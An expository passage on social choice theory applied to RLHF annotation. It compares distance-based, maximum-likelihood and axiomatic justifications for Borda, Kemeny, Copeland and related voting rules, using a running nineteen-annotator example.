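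We now check that the nearest consensus gives the rule's winners. A consensus profile is at distance 0 from itself and at least 1 from every other, so its own winner is nearest, and by assumption the rule elects that winner. Now take a profile P outside the class. If the rule elects y in P, the class contains a profile in which y is the consensus winner, and that profile is linked to P, so y is at distance 1 from P. If the rule does not elect y in P, no consensus profile with winner y is linked to P, so y is at distance 2. The responses at the smallest distance are therefore exactly those that the rule elects.

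The converse also holds. Under any distance, a consensus profile is at distance 0 only from itself, so a rationalized rule must elect only that profile's winner.

The conditions exclude very few rules. Elkind and colleagues note that almost all voting rules elect the top response when everybody reports the same ranking. The exceptions are rules such as veto, which counts only last places and so ties every response except the one ranked last. Even these rules qualify if the group may also choose the consensus class, because the class can consist of all the profiles on which the rule has a single winner. Hadjibeyli and Wilson weaken the conditions slightly, asking only that the rule agree with the class on consensus profiles and elect only responses that win in some consensus profile.

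A simple example shows how weak this is. One rule elects the shared favourite when all annotators report the same ranking, and otherwise elects the response with the most last places. It meets every condition of the theorem. On the nineteen rankings it elects A, which ten annotators put last, and the theorem guarantees that A wins in the nearest consensus under some distance. Nobody would accept this as a reason to train a model towards A.

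The problem is that the definition of "linked" mentions the rule, so a person has to know which responses the rule elects before measuring how far apart two profiles are. This makes the argument as circular as defending B on the ground that a Condorcet winner should always win. The constructed distance is also useless in practice. In their earlier manuscript, Elkind and colleagues point out that anyone who could compute such a distance quickly could also find the rule's winners quickly, by checking which responses are at distance 1. Kemeny's winner is hard to compute when there are many responses, so the distance constructed for Kemeny is also hard to compute, whereas counting the swaps between two profiles is easy.

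### Distances built from individual rankings

Elkind and colleagues conclude from the theorem that one should restrict the distances. They argue that in a democratic society an outcome should depend on the votes in a simple and transparent way, and they propose distances that compare the two profiles one annotator at a time. Let d be a distance between rankings, and let u₁, …, uₙ and v₁, …, vₙ be the rankings that the n annotators give in two profiles. A votewise distance has the form

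D(U, V) = N(d(u₁, v₁), …, d(uₙ, vₙ)),

where N is a norm, a standard way of measuring the size of a list of numbers. Usually N is the sum, which makes the distance additive. Counting replaced ballots is the case where d is 1 for any two different rankings, and counting swaps is the case where d is the number of pairs on which the rankings disagree.

Each part can vary separately. If the consensus is a shared top choice and distance is counted in swaps, replacing the sum of the distances with their maximum turns Borda into the threshold rule, which elects the response whose worst position on any ballot is best. This rule can't choose among the responses for the nineteen annotators, because each response is last on at least one ballot. If the consensus is a shared ranking, replacing swaps with Spearman's distance, which adds up how many places each response has moved, turns Kemeny into the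 Litvak rule. For the nineteen annotators, BCA and CBA then tie at 44, so B loses the narrow lead it has under Kemeny.

The restriction excludes some rules that people use. Under the single transferable vote (STV), the response with the fewest first places drops out, its ballots pass to their next choices, and the process repeats until one response is left. Meskanen and Nurmi found a distance that produces STV, but it is extremely complicated. Elkind and colleagues prove that no votewise distance produces STV with any of the four classes if the distance treats all responses alike and its norm treats all annotators alike and never falls when an annotator's distance grows.

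The additive case with a shared top choice shows why. Suppose nine annotators rank ABC, nine rank BCA and one ranks CAB. STV drops C, the last ballot passes to A, and A wins by 10 to 9. Let s be the distance added by moving a response from second place to the top of one ranking, and t the distance added by moving it from third. The distance treats all responses alike, so s and t are the same for A, B and C. The total distance is 9t + s to make A the shared favourite and 9s + t to make it B. For A to win, 9t + s must be less than 9s + t, so t must be less than s.

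If the last annotator switches to CBA, STV again drops C, but the ballot passes to B, and B wins. A's total distance is now 10t and B's is 10s, so s must be less than t, which contradicts the earlier result. STV does not count the nine annotators' second-place rankings of B until their favourite drops out, whereas an additive distance must give those rankings the same value in both profiles. The Condorcet class needs no such calculation, since STV sometimes fails to elect a Condorcet winner and so fails the condition of the universal theorem.

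Other rules, such as Young's, are harder to match to a consensus class and a distance. Young's rule finds the largest group of annotators whose rankings alone have a Condorcet winner, so it counts the ballots that must be removed. Meskanen and Nurmi claimed that it results from combining the Condorcet class with a distance that counts replaced ballots. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2012), in *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type*, show that this combination gives a different rule, which nobody had studied before.

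The obstacle with Young's rule is symmetry. Deleting ballots leads from a larger profile to a smaller one but never back. If one allows additions as well, the measure becomes symmetric, but adding an annotator who ranks a response first helps it more than deleting an opponent does, and the rule changes. The solution in that paper starts from pairs of profiles in which one contains all the ballots of the other, and gives each pair the length

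2 − 1/(k + M² + 1),

where k is the difference in the number of ballots and M is the number in the larger profile. The distance between two profiles is the length of the shortest route between them. Deleting ballots leaves M unchanged and adding them raises it, so every deletion is cheaper than any addition. The construction works, but it is hard to imagine anyone choosing this distance for a reason other than getting Young's rule out of it.

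The symmetry requirement seems questionable here. The argument for minimal change concerns only the distance from the actual profile to the consensus, so the distance back has no obvious relevance. Hadjibeyli and Wilson do not require symmetry, and in their version Young's rule follows from a plain count of deletions.

### Why a shared top choice leads to scoring rules

The clearest result about votewise distances concerns the class in which all annotators have the same favourite. Suppose the distance is additive and treats all responses alike, and that moving a response to the top never requires a smaller distance from a lower position than from a higher one. Relabelling the responses turns any ranking with a given response in place k into any other ranking with some response in place k, without changing any distance. So the distance needed to move a response from place k to the top depends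 only on k, and we can write it as βₖ, with β₁ = 0.

With m responses, give place k the points αₖ = βₘ − βₖ. These are positive or zero and never rise as one goes down the ranking. The total cost of making y everybody's favourite is the sum of βₖ over the n places that annotators give y, which equals

nβₘ − (y's total points).

The response that needs the least total change to the rankings to become everyone's first choice is therefore the one with the most points, so the rule is a scoring rule. The same argument in reverse converts a scoring rule's points into distances. Counting replaced ballots puts every lower place at the same distance from the top and gives plurality, while counting swaps of adjacent responses puts each place one unit farther away than the place above it and gives Borda.

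Elkind and colleagues credit the original result to Lerer and Nitzan, who proved that their class of additive distances yields exactly the scoring rules whose points strictly decrease. The later version covers every scoring rule, because it allows measures that put some different rankings at distance zero. If the measure must be a proper distance, the result covers exactly the scoring rules that give more points for a first place than for a second, which includes plurality but not veto. Elkind and colleagues offer this as an alternative to Young's characterisation of scoring rules by axioms.

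For the nineteen annotators, the total distances are 2s + 10t for A, 8s + 5t for B and 9s + 4t for C, where s and t are again the distances for lifting a response to first place from second and from third. B's total exceeds C's by t − s, which is never negative, so B cannot win outright under any distance of this kind. C beats A if s is less than six-sevenths of t, and A beats C if it is more.

One can think of this as giving swaps different weights. A swap between second and third place might count for less than a swap at the top, if one believes that annotators take more care over their favourite. A wins if a swap at the top counts for more than six times as much as a swap at the bottom, and C wins if it counts for less than that. Once a developer accepts this class, the choice between A and C depends only on this ratio, and B cannot win even though it is the Condorcet winner.

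### Which properties a rule takes from its distance

Restricting the distances also lets us infer how a rule behaves from how it was built. The rule treats all annotators alike if the consensus class and the norm do, and it treats all responses alike if the class and the distance between rankings do.

If consensus means a shared top choice and the distance is additive, the rule is also consistent, meaning that if two groups of annotators, counted separately, have at least one winner in common, the combined group elects exactly the winners they have in common. This is because the combined group's distance from unanimously ranking a response first is the sum of the two groups' distances. Consistency would be useful to a developer who collects labels in batches. Kemeny's rule is not consistent when it chooses a single response, but Hadjibeyli and Wilson point out that it is consistent when the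 output is a whole ranking.

Monotonicity requires that a winning response still win after an annotator moves it up their ranking. Elkind and colleagues prove that the rule is monotonic when the consensus is a shared top choice or an absolute majority, as long as the distance treats all responses alike and never counts lifting a response as a smaller change when it starts further down. When the consensus is a shared ranking, they prove it for additive distances that meet a stricter condition, which the swap distance meets but Spearman's distance does not.

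The Condorcet class behaves worst. It gives the Dodgson rule when combined with the swap distance that Borda and Kemeny also use. This rule is not monotone, and its winner can change when the number of annotators grows but the share giving each ranking stays the same. Hadjibeyli and Wilson give an example from Fishburn with seven annotators and eight responses. Each annotator ranks seven of the responses in a different rotation of one order and puts the eighth, x, in fifth place. To become a Condorcet winner, x needs 7 swaps and each of the others needs 6, so x loses. If three annotators give each ranking instead of one, x needs 14 swaps and each of the others needs at least 15, so x wins.

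Under Dodgson's rule, the reward can change when the developer hires more annotators with the same opinions in the same proportions, which is hard to defend. This defect comes from rounding, since a majority of seven needs four votes, which is a larger share than eleven out of twenty-one. Elkind and colleagues show that taking the maximum over annotators instead of the sum removes the defect and also makes the winner easy to compute, unlike the Dodgson winner. The framework's main advantage is probably that it lets a designer find the faulty part of a rule and replace it.

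### What is left to decide

The proponents do not claim to have found the one right rule. Elkind and colleagues say that a voting rule represents a society's agreement about what counts as a just outcome, and that this agreement may differ between societies. Hadjibeyli and Wilson say that the key is to choose a "small" consensus class and a "natural" distance. A rule is then justified if annotators, or the developers who act for them, have reasons to choose its consensus class and distance over others.

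In the running example, the winner depends mostly on the choice of consensus class. B wins under any distance if the class is Condorcet, but cannot win under any additive distance that meets the conditions above if the class is a shared top choice. Calling B's narrow majorities a consensus, however, only restates one side of the dispute between B and C. A shared ranking is the least controversial class, since nobody could object to following a ranking that everyone reports. It is also the furthest from the actual votes, so the justification depends more on the choice of distance.

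Requiring votewise distances does not supply that argument. Elkind and colleagues construct a votewise distance that produces plurality when the consensus is a shared ranking. Two different rankings are 1 apart if they have the same top response, or if one turns into the other by moving responses from the front to the back in order. Otherwise they are 2 apart. For the nineteen annotators, the nearest shared ranking with A on top is at a total distance of 19, and the nearest with B or C on top is at 20, so A wins, whereas B would win if distance were counted in swaps. This distance satisfies all the formal conditions, but it makes moving a favourite to the bottom (ABC to BCA) a smaller change than swapping the top two (ABC to BAC). Most people would rightly call it unnatural, but that judgment relies on a sense of what disagreement between rankings means, which the framework doesn't provide.

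A rationalization also does not identify the reason for using a rule, since plurality can be derived from both a shared top choice and an absolute majority. Hadjibeyli and Wilson construct a rule with four candidates that changes when its consensus class is enlarged to include every profile on which the rule already picks a single winner, even though the distance stays the same. Borda, Kemeny and Copeland do not change when their classes are enlarged in this way. A group that used the four-candidate rule and came to treat every profile with a single winner as a consensus would, by its own method, have to adopt a different rule.

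All of these distances also need complete rankings, which developers often don't have. If an annotator has compared only two responses, developers can't count the swaps needed to move a third response up that annotator's ranking. Elkind and colleagues leave the extension to incomplete preferences for later work.

Most of all, though, the view lacks a reason for the people who lose to care about the nearest consensus. No annotator has agreed to any of the seventeen swaps that would make C everybody's favourite, and someone who put C last might reasonably ask why it matters that ballots nobody cast would have been unanimous. To answer, a defender of the view has to explain what a swap stands for. Hadjibeyli and Wilson mention that the number of replaced ballots can be interpreted as the number of voters one would have to bribe, and that swaps are related to models of voter error. The bribery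 interpretation gives no reason to elect anybody, but the error interpretation might. If annotators were trying to report the same correct ranking and sometimes put two neighbouring responses in the wrong order, undoing the fewest swaps would be a way of finding the correct ranking.

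## The view that the rule should estimate a true ranking

The idea that votes are fallible reports of a correct answer goes back to Condorcet, who used it in 1785 to defend majority voting. He assumed that one option really is better, that voters judge independently, and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Votes are then evidence, and the rule should return the answer they best support.

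Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives the example of a hundred people who are each right 60 per cent of the time and who split 55 to 45 between two options. That split is about 58 times as probable if the majority is right as if the minority is right, since (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58. Statisticians call this way of reasoning maximum likelihood, which means choosing the hypothesis under which the observed data would have been most probable.

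### How the Kemeny rule follows from a model of error

With three or more responses, the argument requires a noise model, which assigns an assumed probability to each ranking an annotator might give, depending on the correct ranking. In Condorcet's model, now usually named after the statistician Colin Mallows, an annotator compares each pair of responses separately and is right with the same probability p, which is above one half. If the answers form a cycle, the annotator repeats all the comparisons until the answers form a ranking.

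Suppose the correct ranking is r, and an annotator's ranking v disagrees with it on d(v, r) of the M pairs. The chance of getting exactly those pairs wrong is p^(M−d) (1−p)^d, which equals p^M φ^d with φ = (1−p)/p. Starting again after a cycle rescales all these chances by a constant that is the same whichever ranking is correct, so

P(v | r) = φ^d(v, r) / Z.

The annotators err independently, so the probability of the whole profile is the product of n such terms, φ^D(r) / Zⁿ, where D(r) is the total number of pairwise disagreements between r and all the annotators. Since φ is less than 1, this probability is highest when D(r) is smallest, so the maximum-likelihood ranking is the one the Kemeny rule picks.

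Condorcet solved the problem for two and three options but seems to have become confused about larger numbers. Young (1988) showed in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that Condorcet had nevertheless proposed a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking. Using the rule doesn't require knowing p. For the nineteen annotators, BCA has the lowest total, 25, so it is the most likely ranking for every p above one half.

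The rule also gives a ranking when the majorities form a cycle. In one of Young's examples, sixty voters judge which policy will cut crime most per dollar. More police beats longer sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences beat training for ex-convicts by 42 to 18, and training beats more police by 35 to 25. If a correct ranking exists, at least one of these majorities is wrong. The most likely ranking goes against the narrowest majority and puts longer sentences first, training second and more police last.

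### The likeliest ranking and the likeliest best response

A developer may care less about the whole ranking than about which response is best, and the two questions can have different answers. Suppose that all six rankings were equally probable before anyone voted. The nineteen votes then give them these chances of being correct:

| Ranking | Total disagreements | Chance if p = 0.55 | Chance if p = 0.7 |
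|---|---|---|---|
| BCA | 25 | 29% | 61% |
| CBA | 26 | 24% | 26% |
| CAB | 27 | 20% | 11% |
| BAC | 30 | 11% | 0.9% |
| ABC | 31 | 9% | 0.4% |
| ACB | 32 | 7% | 0.2% |

The chance that a response y is the best is the sum over the rankings that start with y:

P(y is best) = Σ φ^D(r) over rankings r with y first, divided by Σ φ^D(r) over all rankings.

At p = 0.55, the chance of being first in the true ranking is about 0.44 for C, 0.40 for B and 0.16 for A. BCA is still the most likely ranking, but C comes first in the next two. At p = 0.7, B's chance is 0.62 and C's is 0.37. B becomes more likely than C to be first when p rises above about 0.594.

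Young pointed out that Condorcet was therefore wrong, strictly speaking, to claim that a Condorcet winner is always the most likely to be the best, and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate. When p is close to one half, φ is 1 − ε for some small ε, so each term φ^D in the sum is roughly 1 − εD. The response most likely to be best is then the one for which the rankings that start with it have the fewest disagreements in total. The totals are 26 + 27 = 53 for C, 55 for B and 63 for A. Pairs that don't involve y add the same amount for every y, because half of the rankings that start with y put such a pair in one order and half in the other. The totals therefore differ only because of how often annotators ranked a rival above y, which is lowest for the Borda winner. When p is close to 1, the single ranking with the fewest disagreements outweighs all the others, so the response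 most likely to be best is the one that Kemeny's rule puts first.

Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, think that Young's calculation mistakenly used a different model, in which both the truth and the votes may contain cycles. They credit Ariel Procaccia and others with the proof for rankings. With three responses, the choice of model doesn't affect which response is most likely to be best, because if one response beats the other two, the three form a ranking whichever of those two is better. With more responses, the two models can disagree. Finding the response most likely to be best is quick if cycles are allowed, but for rankings it is as hard as the hardest problems in a large class that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

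So someone who wants the best response has to estimate p as well. BCA fits the nineteen rankings best when p is about 0.55, which favours C, but it fits them nearly as well at 0.6, which favours B. More annotators would help. If 190 people voted in the same proportions and p were 0.55, B's chance of being best would rise from 0.40 to 0.87, and the winner would change from C to B. Changing the winner when the developer hires more people with the same opinions was a defect in Dodgson's rule, but it is reasonable here because the extra votes are evidence about which response is best.

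### Which rules have a noise model

Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, reversed Condorcet's question by starting from the rules people use and asking whether each is the maximum likelihood estimator for some noise model. If annotators' errors may depend on one another in any way, every rule is, because the model can give probability zero to every profile on which the rule would return something other than the truth. This justification is as empty as one based on a distance defined in terms of the rule itself. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore require the votes to be independent, with the same error probabilities for everyone.

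Every scoring rule picks the likeliest correct winner under some model of annotators' errors. Suppose each annotator independently puts the correct winner in a given place with probability proportional to 2^s, where s is the number of points for that place. The probability of the whole profile is then proportional to 2 raised to the correct winner's total points, so the response with the most points is the likeliest winner. For Borda with three responses, an annotator ranks the best one first, second or third with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. C has 21 points and B has 20, so the votes are twice as probable if C is best as they are if B is best. For plurality, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and A is the likeliest winner.

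Copeland is not a maximum likelihood rule if votes are independent given the true ranking. Under independence, the probability of two batches together is the product of their separate probabilities, so a ranking that is likeliest on each batch must be likeliest on both combined. Take a first batch of nine annotators, three each for ABC, BCA and CAB. Every response wins one pairwise contest, so Copeland ties them all. In a second batch, three annotators rank CBA and two rank BAC, and Copeland returns CBA. If Copeland were a maximum likelihood rule, the tie would mean that the first nine votes are equally probable under every true ranking, so combining the batches would still give CBA. But in the combined batch B beats both A and C by 8 to 6, and Copeland returns BCA.

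Conitzer and Sandholm use the same test to exclude three other rules: Bucklin, maximin, and ranked pairs. Bucklin favors the response with the smallest k such that a majority of annotators rank it in their top k. Maximin scores each response by its worst pairwise result. Ranked pairs accepts pairwise majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle.

Copeland's failure matters because fitting a reward to majority labels gives the Copeland order. Developers often justify using majority labels by calling minority votes noise. But if those votes are independent noise, the size of each majority is evidence about the true ranking, and no noise model makes it right in general to discard that evidence. In practice, this does harm only when the profile has cycles or ties, since Copeland otherwise agrees with Kemeny.

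A simple ranking scoring function uses each vote v to give every possible ranking r a score s(v, r), then picks the ranking with the highest total. In *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia prove that, when the output is a ranking, a rule that treats all responses alike is a maximum likelihood rule for some noise model if and only if it has this form. To turn a noise model into scores, they let s(v, r) be the logarithm of the probability of v given r, so the product over votes becomes a sum. To turn scores into a noise model, they let the probability of v given r be 2^s(v, r) divided by the sum of such terms over all possible votes. That sum is the same for every r because the rule treats responses alike, so dividing by it doesn't affect which r wins. For Kemeny, s(v, r) is the number of pairs on which v and r agree.

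The single transferable vote has a noise model only if the number of annotators has an upper limit. No noise model works without a limit, because a difference of one first-place vote in an early round has to outweigh any number of votes in later rounds.

The test is stricter when the output is a winner instead of a ranking. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) explains that only scoring rules pass among those that treat responses alike and change their winners without sudden jumps as the vote shares change. This doesn't contradict the calculation in which B was most likely to be the best response at p = 0.7, because votes in that model are independent given the whole correct ranking, but not given only the best response.

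### What Borda and Kemeny assume about mistakes

It is easy to find some noise model for a rule, so we have to ask whether the model is believable. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, in *Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules*, call Kemeny's noise model extremely natural and say that the one Conitzer and Sandholm gave for scoring rules seems to have no simple interpretation. They also examine whether one function can measure both distance to consensus and how improbable a vote is. For Kemeny, the number of swaps measures both. Plurality and Borda each have a noise model and a rationale in terms of consensus, but these require different functions.

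Borda's noise model has a simpler form than this suggests, though. When the output is a ranking, Conitzer and colleagues obtain Borda by multiplying each response's points in the vote v by its points in the result r and adding up the products. A little algebra turns this score into a constant minus half of

Σ (place of y in v − place of y in r)²,

summed over the responses y. So the Borda order is the likeliest ranking if annotators' rankings become less probable with the squares of the places by which they move each response. (Squared displacements violate the triangle inequality, so they don't form a distance.)

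The Kemeny and Borda rules make different assumptions about annotators' errors. With three responses, both count swapping two neighbours as an error of 1. Moving one response past both others counts as 2 under Kemeny and 3 under Borda, and a complete reversal counts as 3 and 4. Across the nineteen rankings, BCA has a lower total error than CBA under Kemeny (25 against 26), while CBA has the lower total under Borda (33 against 34). The choice between B and C therefore depends on how rare large mistakes are compared with small ones. Developers could investigate this by giving annotators sets of responses whose correct order is known. That would be a better basis for choosing a rule than which distance feels natural, provided that a correct order exists for the prompts they care about.

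### Rules that survive a wrong noise model

Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah object that a rule may give the maximum likelihood ranking under one particular noise model, while real noise takes unpredictable forms. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (2015), they propose the weaker and more general requirement that the probability of the rule returning the correct ranking approach 1 as the number of annotators grows.

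Two large families of rules do this in every noise model where a ranking is less probable the more pairs it gets wrong. Rules in the first family, such as Copeland and Kemeny, return the majority ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form a ranking. Rules in the second family put response A above response B whenever, for every k, more annotators place A in their top k than place B there. Borda belongs to the second family because a response's Borda count is the sum, over k, of the number of annotators who place it in their top k. Each family also succeeds under many other measures of how wrong a ranking is.

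The families differ in how many annotators they need. In Mallows' model, Kemeny with random tie-breaking needs the fewest of any rule. For every rule in its family, the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of responses, and no rule can improve on that rate. Plurality needs exponentially many. This is a good reason to avoid plurality when there are many responses, but it gives no reason to prefer either Borda or Copeland over the other in the long run.

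This approach can be tested, because if both rules find the truth in a large enough group, they must agree there. Suppose that 19,000 annotators voted in the same proportions as the nineteen. Borda would still put C first and Copeland B, so no noise model under which both rules find the truth could be correct. If BCA were the truth, BAC should be more common than ACB, since BAC gets one pair wrong and ACB gets all three. But nobody gave BAC, and three annotators gave ACB. That could be chance among nineteen people, but not among 19,000. If Borda and Copeland still disagree however many annotators vote, the annotators are probably not making random errors about one ranking, and in that case estimation gives no reason to prefer either rule.

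All these guarantees also assume that annotators report honestly. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) looks for rules that still estimate the true ranking well when a large group colludes, which maximum likelihood does not ensure.

### What Bradley-Terry training estimates

Developers mostly have separate comparisons rather than full rankings. Xia and Conitzer's *A Maximum Likelihood Approach towards Aggregating Partial Orders* extends the method to such data with models that treat each pair independently. The resulting rules include Kemeny and Borda as special cases.

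Bradley-Terry reward learning is a maximum likelihood method too. Its model belongs to a family in which a person draws a random score for each option and ranks the options by score. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) studies this family. Suppose each response y has a true quality r(y), and an annotator perceives it with an independent error from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. Annotators' choices then follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and minimising the loss finds the qualities that make the observed choices most probable.

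This model explains why the default fit favours C. Mallows' model makes every pair equally hard to judge, so C's 12 to 7 win over A shows only that C is probably better than A. In the Bradley-Terry model, people make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, so a wide margin suggests a large gap. C appears to be well above A, and B only slightly above it. This evidence that C is better than B outweighs B's one-vote win over C. Young relates that Condorcet objected to Borda's method because it judges two candidates by their results against a third, which he thought irrelevant. He was right if all pairs are equally hard to judge, but if close pairs are harder, as seems more realistic, the results against A are relevant evidence.

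A developer whose annotators share one standard therefore has a decent argument for the usual loss. Even if the errors follow Mallows' model instead, the fitted rewards follow the Borda order when annotators compare all pairs equally often, and that order converges to the true ranking as the data grow.

If annotators have different values, the same calculation estimates something other than a true ranking. Suppose that 60 per cent of comparisons favour a short answer over a long one, so the fitted gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It might be that the short answer is slightly better for everyone and each annotator misjudges the pair 40 per cent of the time, or that 60 per cent of people firmly want short answers and 40 per cent firmly want long ones. With one label per annotator, both cases produce the same data. Asking the same people again could separate them, because random errors would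 vary between occasions and firm preferences wouldn't.

In the second case, 0.41 summarises how preferences are divided in the population. It doesn't measure how much better the short answer is for anybody. Collecting more labels makes the summary more precise but doesn't turn it into an estimate of quality.

### When disagreement is not error

Young distinguishes a rationalist view of voting, in which people disagree because they misjudge the merits of the options, from a relativist view, in which they disagree because they have different preferences or values. Annotators often seem to fit the relativist view. Someone who prefers a blunt answer to a gentle one has not misread either, and if there is no correct ranking, it is meaningless to call one ranking the most likely to be correct.

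Young replies that many groups do agree on the goal and disagree only about how to reach it. Jurors want to know whether the defendant is guilty, and members of a central bank may all want the same inflation rate. The same is true of some annotation. If two answers give different doses of a drug, an annotator who prefers the wrong dose is mistaken, and outvoting that person needs no further justification.

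In such cases, the estimation view also implies that voters should be weighted by how often they are right. The best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is log(p/(1−p)). Young imagines a five-member bank committee in which two members have been right 90 per cent of the time and the other three 60 per cent. Each of the first two should get about 5.4 times as many votes as each of the others. A developer could weight a pharmacist's judgments of doses in the same way, but has no comparable reason to give anyone's taste in tone extra weight.

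The model's assumptions can fail even on factual tasks. Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, point out that independence is unrealistic when voters influence one another, and annotators who follow the same written guidelines may well share mistakes. If most of them overrate the accuracy of confident prose, hiring more of them doesn't help. If annotators judge independently and each is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 33 per cent of the time with 19 annotators and about 16 per cent with 101.

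These cases also cover only part of RLHF, since developers use it mainly for qualities such as style. A single comparison often mixes fact and style. For example, an answer about medication can give the right dose in a cold tone. The estimation argument would apply more cleanly if annotators judged accuracy separately from style.

Young's second reply doesn't depend on there being a correct ranking. The Kemeny ranking minimises the total distance to the voters' rankings, so it is a kind of median. He thinks the median is also the best compromise between people whose values differ, and he prefers it to the mean, which minimises squared distances and so gives extreme opinions more influence. This may be a good argument for Kemeny, but it repeats the nearest-consensus argument and faces the same objection.

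*Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a rule is a maximum likelihood rule for some noise model if and only if it maximises total utility for some way of assigning utilities. The score s(v, r) can be the logarithm of the chance that someone votes v when r is true, or it can be how satisfied a person with ranking v is with the result r. The mathematics therefore can't show whether annotators are estimating a true ranking or expressing their own preferences. Anyone who defends a rule as an estimate has to argue separately, for each kind of prompt, that there is a true ranking to estimate.

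## The view that axioms should fix the rule

Developers who don't see annotators' disagreements as mistakes about a correct answer can still ask how to treat those disagreements fairly. The axiomatic view starts from general conditions, or axioms, that any fair rule should meet, and looks for the rules that meet all of them. The search can fail, since Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all four of his conditions. A characterisation theorem instead shows that exactly one rule, or one family of rules, meets a short list of conditions. Anyone who accepts those conditions must then accept the rule or family, whichever response they hoped would win.

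Kenneth May's 1952 theorem shows that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two responses that satisfies three conditions, none of which refers to majorities. The conditions are anonymity (the result stays the same if annotators trade votes), neutrality (if every annotator swaps the two responses on their ballot, the result swaps too) and positive responsiveness (if a response is tied or winning and an annotator switches to it, it wins). When the votes split evenly, swapping the responses leaves the number of votes for each unchanged, so anonymity and neutrality force a tie. If one annotator then switches sides, positive responsiveness makes the response that gained the vote win, and it keeps winning as more annotators switch to it. The response with more votes therefore always wins.

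### Conditions that lead to scoring rules and to Borda

With three or more responses, the most important condition is reinforcement, called consistency earlier. It requires that if two groups share any winners, the merged group must elect exactly those winners. If a developer collects rankings in two batches and C wins in each, it would be strange for B to win when the batches are combined.

Young proved in 1975 that a rule for electing winners from any number of annotators' rankings is a scoring rule if and only if it satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, explain continuity as the idea that a tiny group should at most break ties in the outcome chosen by an overwhelmingly large one. Without continuity, the axioms also allow rules that use one scoring rule to break ties in another,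 such as choosing the plurality winner with the highest Borda count. In Smith's version for collective rankings, published in 1973, reinforcement applies to each pair of candidates, so if two groups both rank B above C, the merged group must too.

Plurality and Borda both meet these conditions. To single out Borda, Young had used a different list in 1974:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all responses alike.
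- Reinforcement, as above.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one annotator, that person's favourite wins.
- Cancellation: if the annotators split evenly on every pair, all responses tie.

The cancellation axiom rules out plurality. It requires all options to tie whenever annotators split evenly on every pair. If one annotator ranks three responses ABC and another ranks them CBA, every pair is evenly split, but plurality counts only first choices, so it elects A and C and leaves out B.

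The list leads to Borda roughly because it makes the winners depend only on the majority margins. Suppose two profiles, P and Q, have the same majority margin on every pair, and let Q* be Q with every ranking reversed. Q and Q* together split evenly on every pair, so all responses tie, and by reinforcement adding them to P leaves P's winners unchanged. P and Q* together also split evenly on every pair, so adding them to Q leaves Q's winners unchanged. Both additions produce the same combined profile, so P and Q have the same winners.

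With three responses, let m(A, B) be the margin of A over B, and let s(A) be the sum of A's margins over its two rivals, which puts responses in the same order as their Borda counts. A little algebra gives

m(A, B) = (s(A) − s(B))/3 + k, where k = (m(A, B) + m(B, C) + m(C, A))/3.

The same k appears in m(B, C) and m(C, A), so it has the same effect as adding a Condorcet cycle to the profile. Neutrality makes a pure cycle a three-way tie, and reinforcement means that adding a tie doesn't change the winner. The winner therefore depends only on the Borda counts. The rest of the proof shows that high counts must win, using faithfulness to rule out the opposite.

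Nitzan and Rubinstein's *A further characterization of Borda ranking method* derives the Borda rule from neutrality, monotonicity, reinforcement and cancellation, without assuming that each annotator's preferences are transitive. Not assuming transitivity suits reward modelling, because an annotator who compares responses two at a time may well prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Why reinforcement conflicts with electing Condorcet winners

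Many people find it just as obvious that a Condorcet winner should win. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule for electing winners can satisfy reinforcement and also elect every Condorcet winner. Brandt and colleagues give a proof with nine annotators, which they credit to Keyvan Kardel:

| Ranking, best to worst | First group | Second group | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
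| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The majorities in the first group form a cycle, but the rule still has to elect at least one response. Suppose A is among the winners. (If it isn't, the responses can be renamed so that it is.) In the second group, A beats C by 2 to 1 and B by 3 to 0, so A is the Condorcet winner and must win. Reinforcement then requires A to be among the winners when the groups merge. But C beats both A and B by 5 to 4 in the merged group, so C must be the only winner, which is a contradiction.

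Using a computer search, Brandt and colleagues found that the conflict arises with eight annotators, and they constructed a rule that avoids it with seven or fewer. If the rule must also treat annotators alike and responses alike, the conflict already arises with five.

A single profile shows the problem for scoring rules. Suppose two of five annotators submit the ranking ABC, and the other three submit BAC, BCA and CAB. A beats each rival by 3 to 2. But A and B each have two first places, two second places and one third place, so every scoring rule gives them the same score, and none can elect A alone.

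The nine-annotator example is awkward for defenders of Condorcet rules because the three newcomers agree, by majority, that A is best, yet adding them can make A lose. Scoring rules avoid this problem, but they must sometimes elect a response that a majority ranks below the Condorcet winner.

### How Kemeny avoids the conflict

Young and Levenglick also showed that a rule can avoid the problem by returning rankings instead of winners. They proved that Kemeny is the only rule of this kind that satisfies neutrality and two further conditions. The first, reinforcement for whole rankings, requires that if two groups share at least one collective ranking, the merged group returns exactly the rankings they share. The second, a Condorcet condition on neighbours, requires that the rule never place C directly above B if a majority prefers B to C, and that it allow two neighbours in either order if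 the annotators split evenly on them.

In the nine-annotator example, Kemeny returns a tie between ABC, BCA and CAB for the first group and ACB for the second. The two results have no ranking in common, so reinforcement does not restrict the merged group's result, which is CAB.

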